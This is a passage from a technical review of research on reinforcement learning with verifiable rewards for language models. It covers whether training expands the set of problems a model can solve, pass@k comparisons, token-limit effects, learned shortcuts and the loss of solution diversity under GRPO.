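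Yue and colleagues measure the remaining room for improvement by subtracting a trained model's pass@1 from its base model's pass@256. By the figures above, this gap is between 41 and 45 points for all six algorithms on the new Omni-MATH problems. A trained model would close the gap if it solved as many problems on the first try as its base model solves at least once in 256 tries.

Using the same temperature for both models could put the trained one at a disadvantage, since its answers vary less at a given temperature. Yue and colleagues therefore raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as random as the base model's. This improved its pass@k slightly but did not close the gap with the base model.

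### Problems gained and lost

A pass@k curve shows how many problems a model solves but not which ones. Yue and colleagues compared which problems Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRLZoo version solved.

| Solved at least once by | AIME 2024 (1,024 samples) | MATH-500 (128 samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Only the base model | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Only the trained model | 0.0% | 1.0% |
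| Neither model | 23.3% | 3.0% |

On AIME 2024, the base model solved four problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved none that the base model missed. This could be luck, since if each of the four problems were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model one time in eight. Under the same assumption, a split at least as lopsided as the one on MATH-500, about 18 problems to 5, would occur only about one time in a hundred.

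With 1,024 samples, the base model solved all five MATH-500 problems that only the trained model had solved. For a fair comparison, the trained model would need the same number of samples on the 18 problems it had missed, and it would probably solve some of them.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. Studies of longer or differently designed training dispute this. The success rates of the 7B base and trained models on Minerva fit part of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero.

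They also tested whether the base model would plausibly generate the trained model's solutions, using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens, so it is low when a model assigns those tokens high probability. For two AIME 2024 problems, they took 16 answers from the trained model and measured their perplexity under the base model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, which means the base model assigned the tokens in these answers fairly high probability. In a second test, on ten problems from the controlled experiment, the perplexity fell further as training went on.

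This is weak evidence that the base model already has every step of the solution, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one token that the base model would choose once in a million tries. That token raises the perplexity of the whole answer by only 1.4%, although the base model would almost never produce the answer. The test does show that the trained model's writing is typical of its base.

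### Sound reasoning and lucky guesses

In the manual checks by Yue and colleagues described earlier, the base model had a sound solution for most of the hardest problems it solved, though some of its successes in mathematics at large k may still be lucky guesses. The trained model did slightly worse, with sound solutions for 23 of 25 problems on GSM8K and four of six on AIME 2024. On problems with images, both models had sound solutions for seven of eight.

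They also removed the AIME problems that looked easy to guess. To find them, they had Qwen2.5-7B answer each problem many times without writing any reasoning, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems looked much the same as before. Results on code give further support, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

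Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion with a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, is the same as pass@k except that it counts a sample as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct.

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge each one several times. They reported results under three rules: accept the reasoning if any verdict was favorable, if most were, or only if all were. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, at up to 1,024 samples.

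The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also soon reached sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that its training was a poor match for this benchmark, since it had practiced only on math problems with whole-number answers.

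They also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of the rollouts for a problem have sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is then 0.41 and its standard deviation 0.49. In a large group, GRPO gives rollouts with sound reasoning an average advantage of +1.00 and those with flawed reasoning −0.43. Training thus favors sound reasoning on average, even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

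Flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer are an important exception to these averages, because they get an advantage of +1.20, the same as sound ones. In this example, they make up about a third of all correct answers. Wen and colleagues saw the effect of this when they repeated the DAPO training. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the beginning, but after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions were still flawed.

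The theorem concerns the average direction of training, so it does not show that the model can solve anything new. The AIME results are more direct evidence, but they depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a terse solution could fail for skipping steps. If pretrained models write more such solutions, this requirement would widen the gap. The researchers checked some of the judge's verdicts on very hard problems by hand and found it fairly reliable, but it made some errors.

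### Prompt templates and answer formats

A base model can also do badly because the prompt discourages it from reasoning at length. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) show that this can lead to a large gain in CoT-pass@k after training. They studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small fine-tuned model that normally writes out its thoughts before answering. A "no-think" template suppresses this by inserting an empty block where the thoughts would go. They trained the model under this template with GRPO for 100 steps on MATH problems, then tested it with and without thinking.

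The table gives pass@k on 250 of the harder MATH problems. The last column gives the share of 50 very hard problems for which at least one of 192 samples had both a correct answer and reasoning that a judge model accepted.

| Model | Template and token limit | pass@1 | pass@256 | Hard problems with a sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No-think, 8,000 | 25.8% | 89.6% | 16% |
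| After training | No-think, 8,000 | 62.9% | 92.8% | 52% |
| Before training | Thinking, 16,000 | 61.4% | 92.8% | 50% |
| After training | Thinking, 16,000 | 68.6% | 93.2% | 60% |

Under the no-think template, training raised the share of hard problems with a sound solution from 16% to 52%, but enabling thinking in the untrained model raised it to 50%. When both models could think, training added 10 points, or five problems out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 20. A second model, trained with thinking enabled throughout, was only 2 points ahead of the untrained one. Most of the apparent gain in coverage therefore came from undoing the effect of the template. The higher token limit does not explain the untrained model's improvement with thinking, because its answers under the no-think template averaged 762 tokens and essentially none reached the limit.

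Lin and colleagues selected the 50 hard problems because the untrained model had failed all of them in 64 earlier no-think samples, which helps explain the model's low starting point. They ran the experiment only once, on a model about one-fiftieth the size of the one Wen and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-32B has no thinking mode to switch off, so a template would have to affect it in some other way. The experiment offers a plausible explanation for the gap on AIME, but a direct test would compare the two 32B models under several prompts.

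Answer formats can distort single-attempt accuracy in a similar way. Yue and colleagues note that pretrained models without worked examples often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This greatly lowers the base model's success rate with one attempt, but much less with hundreds. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B had to answer within 32 tokens and got 3.6% of the problems right. Supplying the opening of the answer box raised this to about 8% without any training, and the trained model reached about 14%, so format accounted for a little under half of the total improvement.

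Training can improve accuracy without better formatting or longer answers. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.7% to 27.4% even when the model had to answer with a number alone and the prompt already supplied the required format.

### Finishing within the token limit

Many models now write thousands of tokens before they answer, so a model can improve its score without reasoning any better, by finishing within the token limit more often. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how often this happens by comparing 20 released RLVR models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with the models they started from. All the starting models were already thinking models, mostly because they had learned to imitate a stronger model's long solutions.

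Single-attempt accuracy is the share of answers that finish within the limit, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct. Yang uses this to split a change in accuracy into two parts:

- Finishing is the change in the share of answers that finish, multiplied by the trained model's accuracy on finished answers.
- Reliability is the change in accuracy on finished answers, multiplied by the share of answers that the base model finishes.

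Suppose the base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right. Accuracy rises from 40% to 76.5%. Finishing more answers accounts for 34 percentage points of the gain (0.4 × 0.85), and greater reliability on finished answers accounts for 2.5 (0.5 × 0.05). This method assigns the part of the gain that depends on both factors to finishing. Assigning it to reliability instead would give 32 points for finishing and 4.5 for reliability.

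A third part, reach, covers problems that one model solves and the other never does. Yang sets these problems aside before calculating the other two parts, with an adjustment so that all three add up to the total change. Each model answered each problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6, under token limits that included the one used in its training. The table shows results for four of the models on 300 physics problems, each at its training limit. Changes are in percentage points and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

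| Trained model | Token limit | Answers finished, base → trained | Finishing | Reliability | Reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 8,000 | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0.0 | +17.8 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek (1.5B) | 16,000 | 82% → 98% | +6.3 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +9.2 |
| QuestA (1.5B) | 24,000 | 98% → 81% | −3.6 | +5.1 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 (32B) | 24,000 | 98% → 97% | −0.9 | +4.7 | +1.3 | +5.2 |

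ProRL v2 has by far the largest gain of the four, and all of it comes from finishing more answers. Its reliability figure is negative partly because the answers it newly finishes are mostly to harder problems, which lowers its average accuracy on finished answers. On problems that both models finish in at least seven of eight attempts, its reliability rises by 2.3 points.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the combined effect of finishing and reliability across all 20 models, counting gains and losses alike. Some models score worse than their bases at these limits because training taught them to write longer answers. At the training limits, 16 of the base models already finished at least 93% of their physics answers, so training could do little to increase that share. Reliability rose in all 16 of these pairs, by 3.2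 points on average.

Raising the token limit closes much of the gap between the base and trained models. Yang selected problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. On these, the trained models got 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models got 65%, while the base models rose from 38% to 59%. A fair comparison needs a limit at least as high as the one used in training, because a lower limit can make a model trained to write long answers look worse than it is.

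The gains in reliability mostly seem to come from steps that the base model can already produce. Yang took 40 physics problems that the base models sometimes solved and the trained models solved more often, and had a language model look for the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the answers differed only in their form or in how the checker had graded them. The language model identified a decisive step on 26 of the others, and in every case it found the same step in the base model's samples. Often the base model had stated the right step in a failed attempt but not carried it through. No person checked these particular findings.

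### Problems that only one model solves

To calculate reach, Yang takes the problems on which the base model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, and adds up the trained model's single-attempt accuracy on them. Yang then subtracts the same sum with the two models swapped, and divides the result by the total number of problems. The subtraction is needed because eight samples often miss a problem that a model can solve. If two identical models each solve a problem 5% of the time, each has a 66% chance of missing it in all eight attempts. On 22% of such problems, the trained model would succeed at least once and the base model never would, just by chance, and the reverse would happen equally often.

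Net reach was small on the 300 physics problems, a harder set of 671, MATH-500 and 276 recent competition problems, ranging from −0.7 to +2.1 percentage points. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, in 128 cases the trained model solved a physics problem that the base model had finished and got wrong eight times. The reverse happened in 153 cases.

Most of the trained models' exclusive successes did not hold up under further checks. Yang drew 56 more samples from the base model for 121 of them, and it solved 87 of the problems. Another 22 were no longer exclusive when both models answered again, and nine were due to the form of the answer, which left three. A separate check of 23 other cases, without the extra samples, found two more that looked genuine, for a total of five out of 144.

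On harder problems, the trained models kept a small advantage. For 19 of the pairs on the 671-problem physics set, Yang took the problems that only one model in the pair had solved and drew up to 24 more samples from each model. In 162 cases, the trained model solved its problem again and the base model still failed. The reverse happened in 70 cases, so the trained models led by about five problems per pair. On the competition problems, the counts were 44 and 17, a lead of about 1.4 problems per pair.

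Strict grading affects these counts too. The automatic checker sometimes rejected answers because their units or notation differed from the answer key's, such as 0.225 mg instead of 0.000225 g. When a language model regraded the physics answers, the 32B Skywork model's net reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4.

The definition also leaves out problems on which the base model got no answer right but left at least one of its eight answers unfinished. Yang counts gains on these problems as finishing or reliability. These gains make up about a tenth of the total for models whose base models usually finish, and a third for three models whose base models often run out of tokens. Counting them as reach would raise the figure for ProRL v2 to 6.7 points. The true amount is probably somewhere in between, because those three models' base models solved 37 of the 84 such cases when given 64,000 tokens.

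Eight samples are too few for reach to confirm or rule out the crossings that Yue and colleagues found with many more samples. In the example at the start of this section, training lowered the success probability on the harder problem from 0.02 to 0.001. The base model would miss that problem in all eight attempts 85% of the time, and the trained model 99% of the time. Usually both would fail, and the results would then not show the loss that puts the base model 38 points ahead at 100 samples.

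## Can a trained model solve problems that its base model could not?

Some trained models solve problems that their base models miss in hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to a new ability, partly because "could not" has three possible meanings:

- The base model gives every correct solution a probability of zero.
- The base model fails within a stated budget, such as 256 samples of up to 4,096 tokens each.
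- The base model lacks a procedure that the trained model uses.

Pass@k directly measures whether a model solves a problem within k attempts, not whether p, its probability of solving the problem in one attempt, is zero. Even after 1,024 failures in a row, p could still be 0.3%, because a model with that p would fail all 1,024 attempts about one time in twenty. The model gives every possible token some probability, so when p is exactly zero, the sampling settings are usually the reason. Many evaluations use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens at each position (for example, those that together make up 95% of the probability). The model then cannot produce an answer that needs one of the discarded tokens.

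The third claim is about how a model solves a problem, but pass@k measures only whether it does. A model can gain coverage without learning a new method, for example by finishing more answers within the token limit, as in some of the pairs that Yang compared. It can also learn a new method for problems that the base model already solved, which leaves coverage unchanged. Testing the third claim therefore requires examining the steps in the solutions and knowing what the base model had already learned.

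### Learning the steps of a solution separately

Training can make a rare solution common without ever sampling the complete solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then completes all ten steps in about 6 of every million attempts. If training used only this problem, with 8 or 16 rollouts per group, every rollout would fail in almost every group.

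But the same steps may also occur in shorter problems. The model solves a two-step problem 9% of the time, so a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success 53% of the time. Training on such problems can therefore make each step more reliable. If it raises the success rate per step to 0.9, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time, even if no rollout for that problem was ever correct.

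| Success rate per step | Success on all ten steps | Average attempts needed | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0006% | 169,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 35 | ~100% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 3 | ~100% |

With 1,024 samples, the trained model can solve a problem that its base model almost certainly could not, even though the base model could already perform every step. The ability is new in the second sense but arguably not in the third. Much of the disagreement is about cases like this.

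The example depends on easier problems that use the same steps. If one of the ten steps had a probability of one in a million and appeared in no easier problem, the model would still almost never find the solution, even if training made the other nine reliable.

### An artificial language with known rules

Nobody knows exactly which procedures an ordinary language model learned in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The language has 20 letters, and its rules let a letter expand into a string of two to six letters. In one version, *a* can become *qs*, *s* can become *iq*, and *q* can become *nd*. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of steps, each expanding a letter or contracting a string back into its letter.

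For the reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a letter several times, and the model had to contract the result back to that letter. For example, it can reduce ndiq to the letter a by contracting nd to q, then iq to s, then qs to a. The model writes out every step within a limit of 256 tokens. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution made of single steps fits within this limit. At difficulty 2 it is one step too long, and each further level, up to difficulty 5, adds another step. Solving anything above difficulty 1 therefore requires a shortcut that replaces several steps. The training problems covered only difficulties 1 to 3.

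The table shows how many of 16 test problems at each level the base model solved.

| Samples per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After training with GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model had failed all 32,768 attempts at these difficulties, which puts its average success probability there below about 0.01%.

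The trained model used two kinds of valid shortcut. A macro merges consecutive contractions, such as turning `qiq` into `a` in one step. A parallel contraction performs independent contractions together, such as turning `ndiq` into `qs`. Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single contractions. Macros became more common from around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. By the end, the model had already used most of the macros in its answers at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than finding each shortcut by luck.

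This is strong evidence that training produced a new procedure, because the pretraining data contained only single steps. However, the new procedure is a compressed version of an old one, and the harder levels are hard only because of the 256-token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might solve some of the same problems one step at a time.

### Why imitating successes did less

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a version with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's successful answers and trains it to imitate them. Both methods used the same problems and drew four answers to each. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then leveled off. GRPO overtook it and led by the most on the hardest problems.

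The fine-tuned model did not lack shortcuts, but most of the ones it tried broke the rules of the language. Such shortcuts could still earn a reward, because the verifier checked only the format, whether each step began where the last one ended, and the final letter. GRPO discourages them by comparing successes with failures. Suppose n of a group's G answers succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, GRPO pushes the shortcut's probability in the direction of

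k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, its frequency in successes minus its frequency in failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model on the successful answer, including the shortcut. With unlimited samples and very small updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction. They differ because training uses a few answers at a time over many rounds.

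The outcome also depended on pretraining. When the researchers made contractions less common in the pretraining data, the model never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. Raising the share of contractions again, but leaving them scattered among expansions, helped little. The pretraining data apparently had to include runs of several contractions before reinforcement learning could compress them.

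### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

In a second experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. They first fine-tuned it to remove one logic gate at a time, using meaningless symbols for the gates so it could not rely on their usual names. This fine-tuned version is the base model in the comparison. Answers were limited to 128 tokens, and the harder circuits required the model to compress one to four steps.

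The base model solved 39 of 40 circuits that needed no compression, but rarely solved those that did, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with only 16 samples. Every solution contained a valid shortcut, and an exact check of the logic found no invalid steps.

The researchers then tested whether the shortcuts also worked in cases that training had not required. In the table, ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", so Y ⊕ Y is always false and Y ⊕ ¬Y is always true.

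| Shortcut | Needed during training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorized particular strings. It extended what it had learned to a third shortcut of the same kind, in which one part of the circuit has a constant value, but not to the fourth, which works differently. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included all four identities in ordinary notation, so the circuits are weaker evidence of a new procedure than the artificial language. They do show the same rise in coverage in a much larger model.

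### Evidence from longer and larger training runs

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a practical task, writing formal specifications in Lean, and found a large gain in coverage. A formal specification precisely defines which inputs a program accepts and which outputs are correct. To pass, a specification had to compile, give the right results on test cases and satisfy several language-model judges. The base model was Qwen3.8-27B after fine-tuning on 19,492 examples, and answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

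Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on 300 held-out problems from 18.7% to 65.7%. With 256 samples per problem, coverage was 85.7% for the base model and 96.3% for the trained model. Of the 300 problems, both models solved 256, only the trained model solved 33, only the base model solved one, and neither solved 10. The split of 33 to 1 is far too uneven to be luck. The trained model also had higher coverage with 8 samples per problem (88.2%) than the base model had with 256. However, the base model's coverage was still rising, by 2.7 percentage points between 128 and 256 samples, so it would probably solve some of the 33 with more samples.

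The reward in this study gave partial credit instead of the usual 1 or 0. A specification that failed to compile earned 0.1, one that compiled but failed its tests earned 0.2, and one that fell short only on the judges' final quality check earned 0.4. Partial credit mattered because 37% of the groups for specification problems contained no rollout that passed every check, and the graded reward still gave a signal in 88% of those groups. The share of rollouts that failed to compile, counting specifications, their repairs and the corresponding program-writing rollouts, fell from 49.0% in the first 40 training steps to 15.5% in the last 40. Partial credit thus served much the same purpose as the shorter problems in the ten-step example. The model also practiced repairing its own failed answers using compiler messages and judges' comments, which a standard RLVR run does not provide.

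The initial fine-tuning complicates the comparison. It lowered the model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 84.1% to 31.0%, and reinforcement learning on specifications and programs then raised it to 69.3%. Some of the improvement on specifications may likewise be the recovery of skills that fine-tuning had suppressed. Recovery cannot easily explain all of that improvement, since the original Qwen3.8-27B solved 14.3% of the specification problems in four attempts, compared with 40.7% for the fine-tuned version.

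ProRL (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, is the usual counterexample to the view that training only makes existing solutions more likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite it as evidence that long training can let a model solve problems that its base model misses even with extensive sampling. According to Wang and colleagues, ProRL found that the range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak. Token limits also matter. Yang traced a later ProRL model's gain on physics problems to finishing more answers within 8,000 tokens.

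Tang, Cao and colleagues (*Ring-Zero*, 2026) tracked coverage while training a trillion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. Pass@1,024 rose early and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards answers the model already favors.

The early rise may also have other causes. The pretrained model rarely wrote out its reasoning, and the reward included a separate point for the required answer format. The trainers also raised the token limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000. Training could therefore have helped the model express solutions that it already had the knowledge to find. Tang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning cannot supply a mathematical concept missing from pretraining. They do not test this directly, but it fits the experiments on the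 artificial language, where shortcuts developed only after suitable pretraining.

### Gains hidden by losses

Coverage can fall even if a model learns to solve new problems, because it may also lose the ability to solve others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use this point in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* to dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion that training adds no new solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem. For testing, they drew 256 samples of up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 0.6.

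They first argue that a typical update can add little to coverage. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. Making the model more reliable on this problem can raise pass@1 but has practically no effect on pass@256. By this estimate, coverage can grow noticeably only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, and most updates in an ordinary run go to other problems. Over the 20 epochs, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

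Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate, so the division is less clean than this suggests. A problem with p = 0.005 yields at least one success in eight about 4% of the time, although its pass@256 is only 72%. The opposite error is much more common. Even if pass@256 is 99%, all eight rollouts will be wrong 87% of the time. The model can therefore already solve many of the problems with no observed success, given enough samples.

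The argument explains why most updates cannot raise coverage, but not why coverage falls. For a problem with p = 1/8 to drop out of coverage, the model would have to become dozens of times less likely to solve it. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to sharpening, which continues even when coverage can rise no further. The table gives averages over Minerva and OlympiadBench, two fairly hard benchmarks.

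| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Stopping after the first five epochs would have kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1 and avoided about half of the loss in coverage. The other 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 percentage points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6.

Chen and colleagues then tracked 976 individual problems from these two benchmarks and AIME 2025. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once, but after 20 epochs it solved only 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved, so it solved 114 fewer problems than the base model overall.

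Some of these changes are sampling noise, but noise should produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain 38 gains against 152 losses. The gains are harder to confirm. If a problem has five successes in the two batches of 256 samples combined and its p has not changed, the chance that all five fall in the later batch is about 3%. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more successes, and with hundreds of problems under study, a few such cases could arise by luck. In contrast, 32 of the lost problems had at least five successes under the base model. The tracking is therefore clear evidence that the model lost problems, but only modest evidence that it gained any.

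A second experiment provides better evidence of gains. Chen and colleagues trained separate versions of the model, each of which learned only from problems with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts out of eight. The version that learned from problems with no correct rollouts had a higher pass@256 than the base model on both of the difficult benchmarks they report. The other versions tended to lose coverage, and the losses grew with the number of correct rollouts.

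GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every answer is wrong, so the researchers gave each wrong answer a negative reward without subtracting the group's average. Each update then made the sampled wrong answers less probable and left more probability for all other answers, including correct ones the model had not yet sampled. The researchers trained each version only once, but the result shows that coverage can rise even when the model never receives a correct solution to reinforce. They based their training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, on this result.

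### Problems that were within reach all along

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents contrary evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

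The way the researchers selected these problems largely explains the result. They counted a problem as wrong if the base model failed it under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so produces one fixed answer. A model that solves a problem in 40% of its samples can easily fail this test. The base model solved the 29 problems 23.5% of the time on average, so it could already solve most of them given several attempts. The result is weak evidence about problems that a base model fails hundreds of times, but it does show that a problem can go from wrong to right on a single-attempt benchmark without any increase in the model's coverage.

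Du and colleagues also separated better reasoning from better formatting in another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They graded its answers twice, using a strict rule that required answer markers and a lenient rule that ignored format. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In a longer run of 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting cannot explain this larger gain, though the base model might still have matched it with repeated sampling.

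To see what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. The features that training strengthened most in the Instruct model involved layout and notation, such as paragraph breaks and mathematical symbols. Artificially strengthening them in the base model raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%, about as high as the short training run had.

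Another set of features was important for arithmetic. Suppressing them in a trained model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them on in a base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added in that comparison. The base model also activated these features, but their activity faded during an answer, whereas in the trained model it persisted. Training seems to have led these small models to use existing components better, and whether that counts as a new procedure depends partly on how "new procedure" is defined.

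### Conditions for expanding coverage

The base model's starting accuracy does not distinguish the positive results from the negative ones. Before reinforcement learning, the specification model scored higher than the base model in Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH experiment, both with one attempt and with 256. Training then raised the specification model's coverage by more than ten points and the other model's by almost nothing at best. A model needs room to improve for training to add coverage, but both models had plenty.

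The studies differ more consistently in whether training gave a useful signal on problems the model could not yet solve. The artificial language and circuit tasks included easier problems that used the same basic steps. The specification task gave partial credit, and the restricted runs by Chen and colleagues penalized wrong answers even when no answer in the group was right. In standard GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0, the only direct signal on problems the model cannot yet solve comes from rare successes, which compete with many updates from problems it already solves.

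The choice of training problems may matter more than the length of training. Chen and colleagues saw coverage fall as the model trained on the same 7,500 problems 20 times, whereas the specification model trained on its 13,637 tasks only once. Long training is not harmful in itself, since macros in the artificial language became the main method only after more than 10,000 iterations.

Pretraining may also explain part of the difference. In the artificial language, the base model had practiced the individual steps, often several in a row, but had never seen them combined into a single step. Reinforcement learning could add these missing combinations, which were easy to build. Models such as Qwen2.5 have already seen many complete solutions to mathematics problems, which may leave fewer useful combinations to discover. The *Ring-Zero* results fit this explanation less well, because coverage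 on mathematics rose early in training with a mostly conventional reward, but that model was far larger and its token limit grew during training.

Apart from the pretraining experiments and the restricted updates, these studies differ in several conditions at once, so they cannot show which condition matters most. A more direct test would be to train the same base model on the same problems with and without partial credit, then compare the two versions' coverage under a token limit high enough for both to finish their answers.

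## Why does training make a model's solutions less varied?

Training with verifiable rewards makes correct answers more probable, but the usual objective does not preserve variety among them. Lochab and colleagues showed that the objective has the same value however a model divides a given total probability among the correct answers, so it does nothing to restore a more even division once the division becomes uneven.

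A model can therefore reach the objective's maximum with or without losing variety. Which happens depends on how training changes the probabilities of its solutions along the way.

### How a small lead grows

The simplest analysis treats the model as a list of complete answers, each with its own adjustable score. (An "answer" can also stand for all the solutions that share one method.) If z_i is the score of answer i, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

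π_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Raising the score of a correct answer raises the success probability p at the rate π_i(1 − p). The factor π_i is there because a small change in score moves a rare answer's probability by very little, so it hardly affects the average reward. A gradient step of size η changes each score in proportion to its effect on the reward, which adds ηπ_i(1 − p) to the score of every correct answer. For two correct answers, A and B, the ratio of their probabilities then changes by

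Δ log(π_A/π_B) = η(1 − p)(π_A − π_B).

Suppose A and B are the only correct answers, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.02, so p is 0.22. With η = 1, the log-ratio grows by 0.78 × 0.18 = 0.14, which raises the ratio of A to B from 10:1 to about 11.5:1, even though both answers earn the same reward. The log-ratio grows faster when the gap between the two probabilities is wider, and the factor 1 − p slows its growth as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

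In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive a more general equation that also covers unequal rewards and conclude that collapse onto a few answers is inevitable. Lochab and colleagues find the same dependence on π_A − π_B for GRPO.

### Why analyses of GRPO disagree

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. They use the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which each answer grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward:

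dπ_i/dt = π_i(r_i − p).

Under the replicator equation, two correct answers have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same percentage and their ratio stays at 10:1. The equation raises every correct answer's score by the same amount, whereas the plain gradient raises a common correct answer's score more than a rare one's. The replicator equation describes natural-gradient training, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores.

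The table shows A and B over a complete run under each rule, with very small steps and all the wrong answers treated as one answer.

| Success probability p | A and B, plain gradient | A and B, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (start) | 20% and 2% (10:1) | 20% and 2% (10:1) |
| 50% | 47.4% and 2.6% (18:1) | 45.5% and 4.5% (10:1) |
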